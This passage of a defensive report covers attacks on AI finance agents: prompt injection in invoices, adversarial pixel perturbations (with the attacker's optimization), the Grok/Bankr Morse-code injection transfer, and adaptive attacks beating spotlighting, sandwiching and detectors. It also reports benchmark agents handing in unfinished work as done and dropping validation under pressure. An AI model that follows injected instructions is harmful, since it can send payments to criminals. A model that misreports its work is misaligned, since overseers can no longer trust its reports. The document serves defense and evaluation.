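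The defense has drawbacks for payment workflows. It raised API charges by 26% to 55% in the tests of longer tasks. The models also misread some of the pictures, especially words that contained a digit or belonged to an email or web address. GPT-5.4 nano read 97.2% of all words correctly but only 92.5% of these, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.4% and 92.7%. Many of the mistakes were in long runs of digits, where models miscounted zeros or repeated part of an account number. Such mistakes matter less to a firm that takes the account number from its supplier master file than to one that copies it from the invoice.

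Pictionary cannot protect against an instruction printed in a scanned invoice, because the defense converts text into an image and the instruction is already in one. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude image-based attacks from the defense's scope. A scan is also a worse case than the images in the study, where the researchers' software chose the font, size and layout. The sender of a scan controls all of these and can enlarge the instruction, repeat it or put it wherever it works best. A firm could remove the sender's control over appearance by running OCR on the scan and redrawing the transcript in its own plain type. However, this would add OCR errors to the model's own errors in reading images, and the model would still have whatever tendency it has to follow instructions in images.

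Chen and colleagues tried several other simple defenses on images tuned against undefended models. The most consistent one gave the model both the image and an OCR transcript, with a warning before and after the transcript that the text was untrusted. The attack's success rate fell to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OCR made Qwen more likely to follow the instruction, but that test differed in two ways. Qwen received the transcript instead of the page, and researchers had not tuned the attack to work through the picture. Halving the image resolution and then restoring it cut success to 4% on GPT-5.5 but only to 57% on Gemini. None of these defenses has been tested against an attacker who knew about it, so the low figures are probably the best a firm could expect. Restricting what the model can do with its tools, by contrast, limits the damage even when the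 model follows the instruction.

### How newer models do

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the newest models, and the companies' own tests suggest that resistance is improving. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 gives a success rate of 31.5% per attempt for adaptive attacks on a browser agent without extra safeguards, compared with 50.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

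OpenAI publishes separate figures for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the instruction comes in material that a tool supplies. An agent that fetches a hostile invoice faces the indirect kind. In August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's October result for the next model, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, implies that about 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. Newer models don't always score higher. VentureBeat notes that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness to known attacks, below the 0.998 of GPT-5.4-thinking. The models described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2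 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November and may do better.

These figures are averages over each company's own test environments, so they can't be compared between companies or read as the chance that a scanned invoice will fool a particular payment system. They also depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of indirect injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. A model that resisted human attackers for 144 hours may therefore still be vulnerable to automated attacks.

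Small rates also add up, because sending another invoice costs almost nothing. If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0287)²⁴ ≈ 0.50.

If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores a printed instruction once will often ignore it again, which helps the firm, but an attacker who learns from failures can improve the odds. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote about an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He agreed that training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His advice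 is relevant to invoice payments because a bank transfer to a criminal's account is often hard to reverse.

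## Small changes to an image that alter the value a model reads

An approver who looks closely can see an instruction printed on an invoice, but even a careful approver would miss an adversarial perturbation. The sender leaves every word and digit in place and slightly shifts the shade of the pixels so that a model gives a wrong answer the sender chose. On the carton invoice, the page would show the supplier's correct account number, but the model would return the criminal's. If the invoice is a plain scan, it has no text layer that could expose the difference.

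### Xerox's false digits and the first attacks on OCR

A scanner can change digits without any attacker. In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine. The copy listed one room at about 22 square meters and a much larger room next to it at only 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, explains that the errors occurred with OCR switched off. To save space, the machine cut the page image into small pieces, stored one piece from each group that looked alike, and reused it across the page. When it matched a 6 to a stored 8, it put a sharp, well-formed 8 where the 6 had been.

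Xerox first recommended its factory settings, but Kriesel reproduced the fault with those too. The company then confirmed a software bug that was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which misleads only the software, this fault also misled people, because anyone who compared the scan with the extracted data would have seen the same false 8 in both, and only the paper original had the right number.

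Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, altered images of words so that Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, read them as their opposites. They tested 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and succeeded for more than 90% of the words in most of the 16 fonts they tried. In a whole email, they changed the date Tesseract read from Tuesday, May 19 to Thursday, May 21, and the length of a visit from 5 minutes to 50. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems* (2020) later disguised such changes as a watermark and used them to change the meaning of the text that software read from a page of a Chinese company's annual report.

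### What the attacker calculates

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, give the attacker's problem in a general form. For a chosen answer, it comes to this:

choose δ to minimize L(φ(x + δ), q, y\*),

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 255.

- x is the original page image, a long list of pixel values from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright).
- δ is the list of changes, one for each pixel value, so x + δ is the altered page.
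- φ is whatever the software does to an image before the model receives it, such as resizing.
- q is the question the firm's software asks, for example what the account number is.
- y\* is the answer the attacker wants.
- L is the loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give that answer. In the standard version it is −log P(y\* | φ(x + δ), q), which falls toward zero as the model becomes certain to answer y\*.
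- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change anywhere on the page, and ε is the limit on it.

With ε = 8, a white pixel can drop from 255 to no lower than 247, which few people would notice. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower L. The attacker's software changes all the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. An attacker without the weights has to estimate those effects by submitting many images to the model, or do the calculation on a different model and hope that the altered image also works on the target.

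### Forcing chosen answers about invoices

Pintore and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 1,000 invoice-related documents, with five questions for each. They attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about a document image without OCR. One version of the attack could alter the whole page slightly. The other could alter only a square in the bottom-right corner, but by much more, and a person might mistake the square for a faint stamp or logo.

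| Model | Limit for the whole page (ε) | Success, whole page | Success, corner patch (ε = 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | 8 | nearly 100% | almost 100% |
| Donut | 32 | just below 80% | below 20% |

These figures are for attacks that forced one answer per document. The answers to other questions mostly stayed the same, which would help a criminal change the account number read from an invoice while the total still matches the purchase order. Forcing several answers at once was harder, and the success rate on Donut was close to zero with just two answers.

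The results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who has the model's weights and knows the exact question and how the software prepares the image. The forced answers were stock phrases such as "Unclear" and "Retry". The paper says the method extends to custom amounts, but it tested no custom amounts or account numbers. Both models also read these invoices poorly before any attack, with average scores of 51 and 41 out of 100 for closeness to the right answer. A limit of 32 lets white paper turn light gray in places, so some of the Donut images may have looked odd to a careful clerk.

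### Causing an error is easier than choosing one

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured separately whether an altered image changed a model's answer and whether it delivered the attacker's text. They altered seven pictures using seven target phrases, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and asked four small open models ordinary questions about the pictures. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

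The answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, but the intended phrase appeared word for word in only two pairs (0.03%), and anything related to it appeared in only 50 (0.76%). Counting every changed answer as a success would have made this attack look very dangerous.

One of the pictures was a scanned shipping bill, and the target phrase for one attack on it was "tell me your card number". The model correctly described the clean scan as a shipping bill from Zertron Corporation. It described the altered scan as a payment receipt from "ZTEHAN CORPORATION" and made up fields for an account number and a bank name, but its output did not include a request for a card number. The bill still produced more target-related content than any other picture, in 13 of 945 pairs, probably because bills often contain payment details.

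The gap between near-certain success in *Counterfeit Answers* and 0.03% here mostly reflects the difference in what each attack had to achieve. Pintore and colleagues calculated a change for one document, one model and one known question. Liu and Lao wanted an image that worked whatever the user asked, and then used a second program to transfer the effect to ordinary pictures. That transfer lost most of the wording. A criminal who knows a firm's software well is closer to the situation Pintore and colleagues tested.

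An attack that only causes errors can be very reliable. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that prints the word "confidential" repeatedly across document pages and alters only the pixels inside the letters. The attacker doesn't need to know what question the model will be asked. The altered pages made Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, get 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean pages wrong, and InternVL2.5 get 71.9% wrong. With an ordinary watermark, the models got 4.0% and 8.9% wrong, respectively. Volunteers said they could still read everything on about 98% of the altered pages.

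A random wrong account number will usually fail its check digits, so this is of little use for redirecting a payment. It could be enough to get paid twice, since a misread invoice number gets a second copy of the invoice past the basic duplicate check. The watermark would also help an attacker who only wants to push invoices into the exceptions queue, where a tired clerk decides whether to approve them.

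### Resizing, compression and printing

The calculation assumes that the model receives the pixels the attacker prepared, but most document systems change them first. Han and colleagues shrank their altered pages and measured how many answers were still wrong. They then made a second version of the attack that accounted for resizing.

| Longest side of the page, in pixels | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL, attack allows for resizing | InternVL2.5 | InternVL2.5, attack allows for resizing |
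|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 97.6% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| 1,920 | 25.3% | 40.9% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| 1,600 | 19.6% | 22.8% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| 1,280 | 16.6% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

Resizing protected one model well and the other poorly. It may also explain the oddest result in *VisInject*, where BLIP-2, one of the four models, gave the same answer to the clean and altered pictures in all 2,205 of its pairs. BLIP-2 received the pictures at half the width and height, which averages out fine changes. But it also compresses images much more heavily than the other three models, and Liu and Lao did not test whether the resizing or the compression protected it.

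Compression can erase small changes too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned, as an outsider would have to do with a paid service. Each page went through JPEG compression before reaching the model. None of the nine pages in their pilot met the threshold for success with up to 181 queries per page, and attempts to change specific fields did not change the output. One demonstration page outside the pilot did send the model into a loop of repeated text. The test was small, so an attacker who made more queries might do better.

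Printing is probably the hardest obstacle for these attacks. Song and Shmatikov got one altered word to survive printing and scanning, so that Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority", but the change had to be about five times larger than for an unprinted image and was plainly visible as noise. Tesseract rejected many images with changes that large. Printing protects a firm only if the invoice passes through paper, and most invoices arrive as files, which preserve any changes an attacker made to the pixels.

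The rest of the page can also help a model read altered text correctly. *AIRRI* (2026) reports that GOT-OCR, a model for reading whole pages, misread nearly a fifth of the characters in slightly altered lines cut out of a page, but made almost no errors on the full page. The paper attributes this to the surrounding text. That should help less with an account number, since the model can't work out from the rest of the page whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

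### Why commercial models have been harder to control

The weights of the leading commercial models are not public, so an attacker has to calculate the change on open models. This has worked poorly when the attack requires an exact output. Chen and colleagues tried three such attacks on three commercial models. Two never produced a correct tool call, and the third did so only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 10% of cases. Liu and Lao uploaded their best image to GPT-4o once, and its response mentioned the distortion and gave the original text correctly.

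Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason is the number of possible answers. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of K labels, so a roughly correct change to the image may still produce the label the attacker wants. A model with a vocabulary of N tokens can write Nᴸ different answers of length L, and only one of them is the attacker's. Small differences in how models divide text into tokens or prepare images can change one character, and a payment to an account number with one wrong character doesn't reach the criminal. The word pairs used to fool Tesseract differed by at most four letters, whereas a criminal's account number will usually differ from the supplier's in most of its digits.

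Attacks that change the gist of a picture transfer much better between models. Several recent ones alter a picture so that a model describes it as if it were a different one, and some also work on commercial models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.

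These rates count a description as a success if it is similar enough to the target picture. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that success falls as the required similarity rises, and that the descriptions can still include details of the original picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported a 17.7% success rate on GPT-5.4 with a strict threshold. Making a model copy out 22 chosen characters would require much more precision than producing a similar description.

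For an insurer, though, the gist may matter most. A model that rates damage from a photograph gives a general judgement, which a claimant might be able to shift without making the model read any exact words. I would worry about this sooner than about account numbers, but that is a guess, because none of the figures here comes from claim photographs. In a roughly comparable case, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) used altered images to get shopping agents past price limits. Images calculated on a single open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, and those calculated on several worked 41% to 45% of the time.

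### Who is still exposed

Firms that run open-weight models are the most exposed, because anyone can download the same weights and test attacks in private. Many firms have good reasons to use these models, such as cost or keeping customers' papers on their own machines. If a firm also uses the default image settings, the attacker has those too. The exact prompt is harder to get, but the watermark attack didn't need it.

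Training the model further on the firm's own invoices may not protect it much against these changes. Han and colleagues tested altered pages on other models without recalculating the alterations. Pages made for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL caused errors in 50% of cases on the 2-billion version, compared with 12% for an ordinary watermark. Between Qwen and InternVL, which have different designs, the rate was only 11% to 12%, a few points above an ordinary watermark. A firm that buys its invoice software should ask the vendor which model it uses.

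Because these attacks transfer poorly between designs, a firm may have a fairly cheap check: it can read the important fields with two unrelated systems, such as an OCR engine and a vision-language model, and hold the invoice if they disagree. Ordinary misreadings would cause some false alarms. An attacker who knew both systems could try to calculate one change that fools both, and none of these studies tested how hard it would be to make them return the same false account number.

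## What finance agents are allowed to do, and how well they check documents

Current finance agents differ in what they are allowed to do after reading an invoice and in how well they detect problems with it.

### What two payables products may do

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent inside Business Central, the company's accounting software for smaller firms. It watches a mailbox, runs OCR on PDF invoices, looks for the supplier in the firm's records and writes a draft invoice. It can't post anything to the accounts. A person has to approve any new supplier record, and any draft before it becomes an invoice.

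Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, lets its software do more on its own. If the customer allows it, the software can turn a draft into a bill when all the policy checks pass and it has accurately assigned the supplier's recent bills to accounting categories, such as a department or a type of expense. The bill then goes to the customer's usual approvers. The software can also pay some invoices by creating a virtual card for the exact amount and entering its details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date. Employee expenses have less protection. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*, Ramp's expense agents can approve low-risk claims with no person involved.

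| Agent | What it reads | What it can write or send | What it can approve alone | Where a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Payables Agent | Emailed PDF invoices, the supplier list, past transactions | Draft invoices, and new supplier records if a person agrees | Nothing | Unclear suppliers, new supplier records, every draft |
| Ramp Bill Pay | Emails, invoices, contracts, purchase orders, budgets, past bills | Drafts, bills, draft replies to suppliers, card payments | The step from draft to bill | The customer's own approval process |
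| Ramp expense agents | Expenses, receipts, the company's policy | Recommendations with reasons | Low-risk expenses | Other expenses |

Some of these features are still being tested. According to Ramp, its inbox automation and policy review are in beta, and only invited customers can have the software fetch invoices from portal links. Ramp (2026) planned to give every customer on its Plus plan an invoice-processing agent by April 28, 2026. It reported, from its own data, that the agent had filled in 85% of accounting fields correctly the first time. Those are fields such as cost categories, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agent reads account numbers or spots fraud. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* lists purchase-order matching and anomaly detection as future features. Microsoft also tested its agent with malicious invoice content but published no success rates. Few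 customers may have switched on some of the features described in product manuals.

Both products handle accounts payable, so they are poor evidence about banks and insurers. Systems in those industries range from fully automatic identity checks to warranty software that only advises an adjuster.

### How one bad reading spreads

Suppose the food company runs an agent like Microsoft's, and the carton invoice arrives with the criminal's account number. The agent looks for the supplier by tax registration number, then by name and address. The criminal copied all of these from a genuine invoice, so the agent matches the invoice to the real supplier. If the company pays only to the account in its supplier master file, the false number stays in the draft and isn't used for payment.

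The case gets worse if the agent finds no match, perhaps because the criminal misspelled the name and left out the tax number. A supervisor can then tell the agent to create the supplier, and it fills in as many fields as it can from the OCR results. If one of those fields is the bank account, the criminal's number is now in the company's own records. Microsoft does block the new record until a person releases it, and points out that companies usually phone a new supplier to confirm the bank account. The agent can't make that call, so it falls to a clerk with an unpaid invoice on the screen, who can also unblock the record without phoning. Once the record is unblocked, the agent searches again, finds the supplier it created and continues processing the invoice.

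A bad reading can also change how the software treats the next invoice. Ramp's software learns patterns from each supplier's past bills, and a customer can use a chat window to save review instructions for one supplier. Suppose the carton invoice raises a warning about the new account, and a clerk who believes the supplier has changed banks tells the software to stop mentioning it. The saved instruction could silence the same warning next month. Once the bill is approved, the agent can also cite it as a reason for filling in a field on a later bill. The test for automatic bill creation relies partly on how accurately the software coded the supplier's recent bills, so a criminal who takes over a long-standing supplier's mailbox benefits from that supplier's good record.

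Attackers can also reach the agent through its mailbox. Microsoft recommends a dedicated address for supplier invoices because it helps keep out other mail. But anyone who learns the address can write to it, and employees can forward invoices to it. The hidden text in the $88,000 invoice emails was meant to trigger that kind of forwarding. In Microsoft's preview version, a supervisor looked at each email and PDF before the agent extracted anything. Microsoft's FAQ describes an email verification step that users can skip to save time. If they skip it, an invoice forwarded by the controller's email agent could reach the draft stage before anyone checks who first sent it.

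That leaves the approver, who can see in Microsoft's draft how many fields need review, with the agent's reasoning beside them. This helps with fields the agent found doubtful, but OCR can read a criminal's account number with high confidence if it is clearly printed. The carton invoice could therefore reach the approver with no field marked for review and no mention of the new bank account. Ramp's policy review compares a bill with contracts, budgets and purchase orders, and the carton invoice probably agrees with most of them. Ramp also runs a separate fraud check before payment, which would have a better chance of catching the invoice.

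### Matching invoices and flagging the bad ones

An approver could rely on such drafts more safely if agents were good at noticing discrepancies. The three-way match task in *AGIBenchmark* is a fairly strict test of this. The agent must post only the invoices that match and list every discrepancy in the rest, and one wrong posting fails the task. Fifteen open-weight models tried it once each, and ten succeeded.

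When a goods receipt changed during the task, six of the ten models that had succeeded without the change failed, and the other five models failed both versions. Each model tried each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference, but every model whose result differed did worse with the change. The agents also received an explicit notice of the change, which a criminal would not provide.

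Another version used 12 tasks, including this one, to test whether agents check that an action has worked. The first attempt to post an invoice returned an unclear status such as "submitted", but the posting had gone through in only half the runs. Posting again without checking may create a duplicate, and stopping may leave the invoice unposted. The sensible course is to look up the invoice's status, which the tools allowed.

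Across the 12 tasks, agents received an unclear reply about whether an action had gone through in 310 runs. In 235 of these, they neither looked up the result nor successfully repeated the action, and in 214 of those 235 they handed in their work as if it were finished. When the action hadn't gone through, the models completed the task in only 14 of 180 runs, compared with 67 of 180 when it had. An accounts payable department should therefore not rely on an agent's report that it has put a suspicious invoice on hold. The tests covered models that a firm can run on its own machines, not the leading commercial models, so the results probably understate what the best agents can do.

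*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could build an invoice checker for a company. Before writing the software, the model could question a simulated employee and look at sample data. The sample data left out several types of fault, so the model had to find out about them by asking. The finished checker compared 60 new invoices with contracts and company policy, and flagged the ones a person should stop.

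Flagging the right invoices counted for 60% of the score, and half of that depended on not missing bad ones. The other 40% came from naming the fault and explaining it. Each model built three checkers, and each invoice received the lowest of their three scores, so one unusable checker reduced the whole result to zero. "Self-testing" in the table means the researchers told the model to write its own tests and use them to improve the checker.

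| Model that built the checker | Researchers' coding tool, self-testing | Researchers' coding tool, no self-testing | Vendor's coding tool, self-testing | Vendor's coding tool, no self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 97 | 82 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 33 | 81 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 11 | not tested | not tested |

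These scores are out of 100 and vary widely within a row. Srivastava and colleagues found no reliable effect of self-testing across their seven tasks, so luck in individual builds probably explains much of the variation here. That is a concern for a company that builds one checker and keeps it. Two people who did the same job with help from Opus 4.8 each scored 99 and rated it the easiest of the seven tasks, while Opus 4.8 working alone averaged 72 over three builds.

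Current software can support a good invoice checker, but it is hard to get the company's rules into the checker and to know whether it works. The models' own tests were a poor guide. In one build by Opus 4.8, the checker's score on the model's tests rose by 55 points while its score on the 60 new invoices stayed the same. The simulated employees also pressed for shortcuts on all seven tasks, and the models gave in to every measured attempt to make them drop validation. A manager who is tired of exceptions might well make that request.

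### Suppliers who cheat and sellers who overcharge

Unlike the invoice tests, where the company's records contained the right answer, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a market where some suppliers cheat and nothing in the records identifies them. Each of 18 models completed five runs, in which it received ¥100,000 and ran online shops for a simulated year. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some inflated their prices or charged membership fees, while others took payment and sent defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order.

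| Model | Order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥259,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.13% | ¥190,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥805,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥1,100 |

A company that judged these agents by profit would pick GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid fraudulent suppliers about 50 times as much cash as Qwen3.5-Plus did. The percentages are rough, because for 15 of the 18 models the spread between runs was larger than the average. Still, the models clearly behaved differently after contacting fraudulent suppliers, which they all did at about the same rate. Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0% of those it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7%.

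Fraudulent suppliers often cheated the same agent more than once. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The agents could keep notes, but only 2.1% of their tool calls involved notes, and no message identified which supplier had sent a bad batch. Unlike the software in the carton example, which retains a false lesson, these agents mostly failed to record which suppliers had cheated them.

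The agents had to pay in full when they placed an order, before any goods arrived. A three-way match would catch the short deliveries but not defective goods that the warehouse accepts.

Overcharging by a genuine seller is harder to detect, since the seller's identity is real and the service arrives. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested software that monitors agents' payments for signs of fraud. They used synthetic traffic modeled on real payments for small online services. In the overcharging cases, the seller charged 15% to 70% more than it had quoted. However, 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote.

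| What happened | Share of cases that the software flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 6.5% |
| Genuine seller charges more than it quoted | 3% |
| Genuine seller adds an invented fee | 0% |
| Genuine seller adds charges in stages | 43% |
| Genuine seller causes repeat payments | 100% |
| Someone replaces the payee | 6% |
| Agent exceeds its spending limit | 90% |

The software flagged one of the 36 overcharged sessions. With about 30 cases of each kind, the gap between 3% and 6.5% means little, but the software clearly couldn't tell overcharging from normal trade. Srivastava and Paul could have set a tighter price limit, but it would have refused roughly a fifth of honest purchases. The perfect result for repeat payments is less impressive than it looks, because the software flags nearly any double payment, including accidental ones.

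A company buying cartons is much better placed to catch an overcharge. Its purchase order fixes the price at $1.205 each, so detecting a 15% overcharge only requires comparing two prices. It can also afford to have someone check, since a review costing $1 is negligible next to a $48,200 invoice but about 143 times the median payment in this study, $0.007. The advantage shrinks for consulting, repairs and other bills with no agreed price, where the payables clerk may know little more than the monitoring software did.

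### The Grok transfer

On May 4, 2026, Bankr, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X, sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $155,000 to $200,000.

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and "whoever controls that account controls the wallet," according to a post by its team quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The team said that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue a transfer instruction.

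The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives the reported sequence of the attack. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which according to BeInCrypto switched on the agent's full transfer powers. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankr. Grok publicly posted the translation, which was an instruction to send the tokens. Bankr treated the post as a command from the wallet's owner, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain.

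Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr left that rule out when it rewrote the agent, but has since added a stronger block. The developer also said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the token's community would discuss the rest, according to CryptoSlate. A company can lose a safeguard in the same way when it updates its payables software, and may not notice unless it repeats its old security tests after each update.

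The case differs from corporate payables in most other respects. There was no invoice, no debt to compare with a purchase order, no supplier master file and no approver between the command and the payment. An agent with the same permissions as Microsoft's could not have made the transfer, and Ramp's virtual cards would at least have limited the loss to the amount of one bill. A bank can sometimes freeze or recall a transfer, as happened with part of Baltimore's money. A token transfer is final once the network accepts it, so the owner can recover the money only if the recipient returns it.

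The membership token does have a counterpart in payables, though: the supplier record that an agent fills in from an invoice. The attacker expanded the wallet's powers by sending it the token, and the agent accepted the change without checking who had requested it. The supplier record likewise lets an outsider's document determine what the system will later accept, although in Microsoft's product a person has to unblock the record first.

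## Keeping the model that reads documents away from the power to act

The Grok transfer needed a model that passed on a stranger's instruction and an agent that could carry it out. A company can try to stop its models from following instructions in documents, or make sure the model that reads a document has no power to act. Defenses that only make a model less likely to follow such instructions are cheaper but much weaker.

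### Warnings, markers and training

A firm can warn the model in its prompt that an invoice is untrusted. It can also mark the invoice's text to distinguish it from the firm's own instructions (spotlighting), or repeat the clerk's request after the invoice (sandwiching). Model developers can also train a model on examples of planted instructions to teach it to ignore them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of attacks. The team instead adapted its attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 participants.

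| Defense against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models that flag suspicious text | above 90% |
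| PIGuard | Separate model that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the criminal's request as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task, as sandwiching does, doesn't help because the agent is still working on it. Suppliers' paperwork often includes real preconditions, so a false one on an invoice would not look strange.

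The attackers in this study had a lot of computing power, and they searched for ways past the detectors using the detectors' confidence scores, which someone submitting an invoice would not see. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call the study a valuable worst-case test but object that its attacks often needed human help, which makes them hard to repeat. Their automated attacker learns only whether an attempt worked and gets six rounds of revision. That feedback is a realistic assumption for payment fraud, since a criminal can see whether the money arrives.

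In tests on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, revising the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which tries to remove planted instructions. These rates are far below those in the 2025 study, but they support its main point that tests with fixed attacks make defenses look better than they are.

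Better models make fixed tests even less informative. *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defense, so almost any security product installed in front of the model would have appeared to work.

### A detector at realistic volumes

Most alerts from an injection detector will be false for the same reason as with forgery detectors, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 20,000 documents a month, two of which contain an attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. In an average month it produces

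- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alerts, and
- 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alerts.

About 0.9% of alerts are real (1.8 / (1.8 + 200)), so staff would look at about 112 alerts for each real one. At five minutes each, all of the month's alerts would take about 17 hours, which a large department could handle. The harder problem is that a clerk who has dismissed a hundred false alerts will probably dismiss the next one too.

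Even if the detector caught every attack, only 1% of its alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, it could flag only about one legitimate document in 11,000. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic if criminals revise their attacks, and the detector would still raise the 200 false alerts even if it caught no attacks.

The company could block flagged documents automatically, but it would then reject about 200 legitimate ones a month. In *AutoDojo*, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI, because both also removed text the agents needed.

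Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. An alert is a good reason to look at a document, but a company shouldn't pay an invoice just because the detector found nothing. It should also record what the detector finds for any later fraud investigation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for screening grant applications that logs suspicious content instead of silently deleting it and leaves the final decision to a human panel.

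### A reader with no tools

A stronger design assumes the model will sometimes follow instructions in the document. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A planning model makes the tool calls but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can also force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format. As the model writes, the software rules out any token that would break the format, so the model can't put a paragraph of instructions in a field that requires a date.

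Suppose the carton invoice carries the criminal's account number, and also a printed line telling the software to email the payments team that the supplier's new bank is confirmed. In a separated design, the following happens:

1. The quarantined model reads the page and fills in six fields: supplier, order number, quantity, unit price, total and account number.
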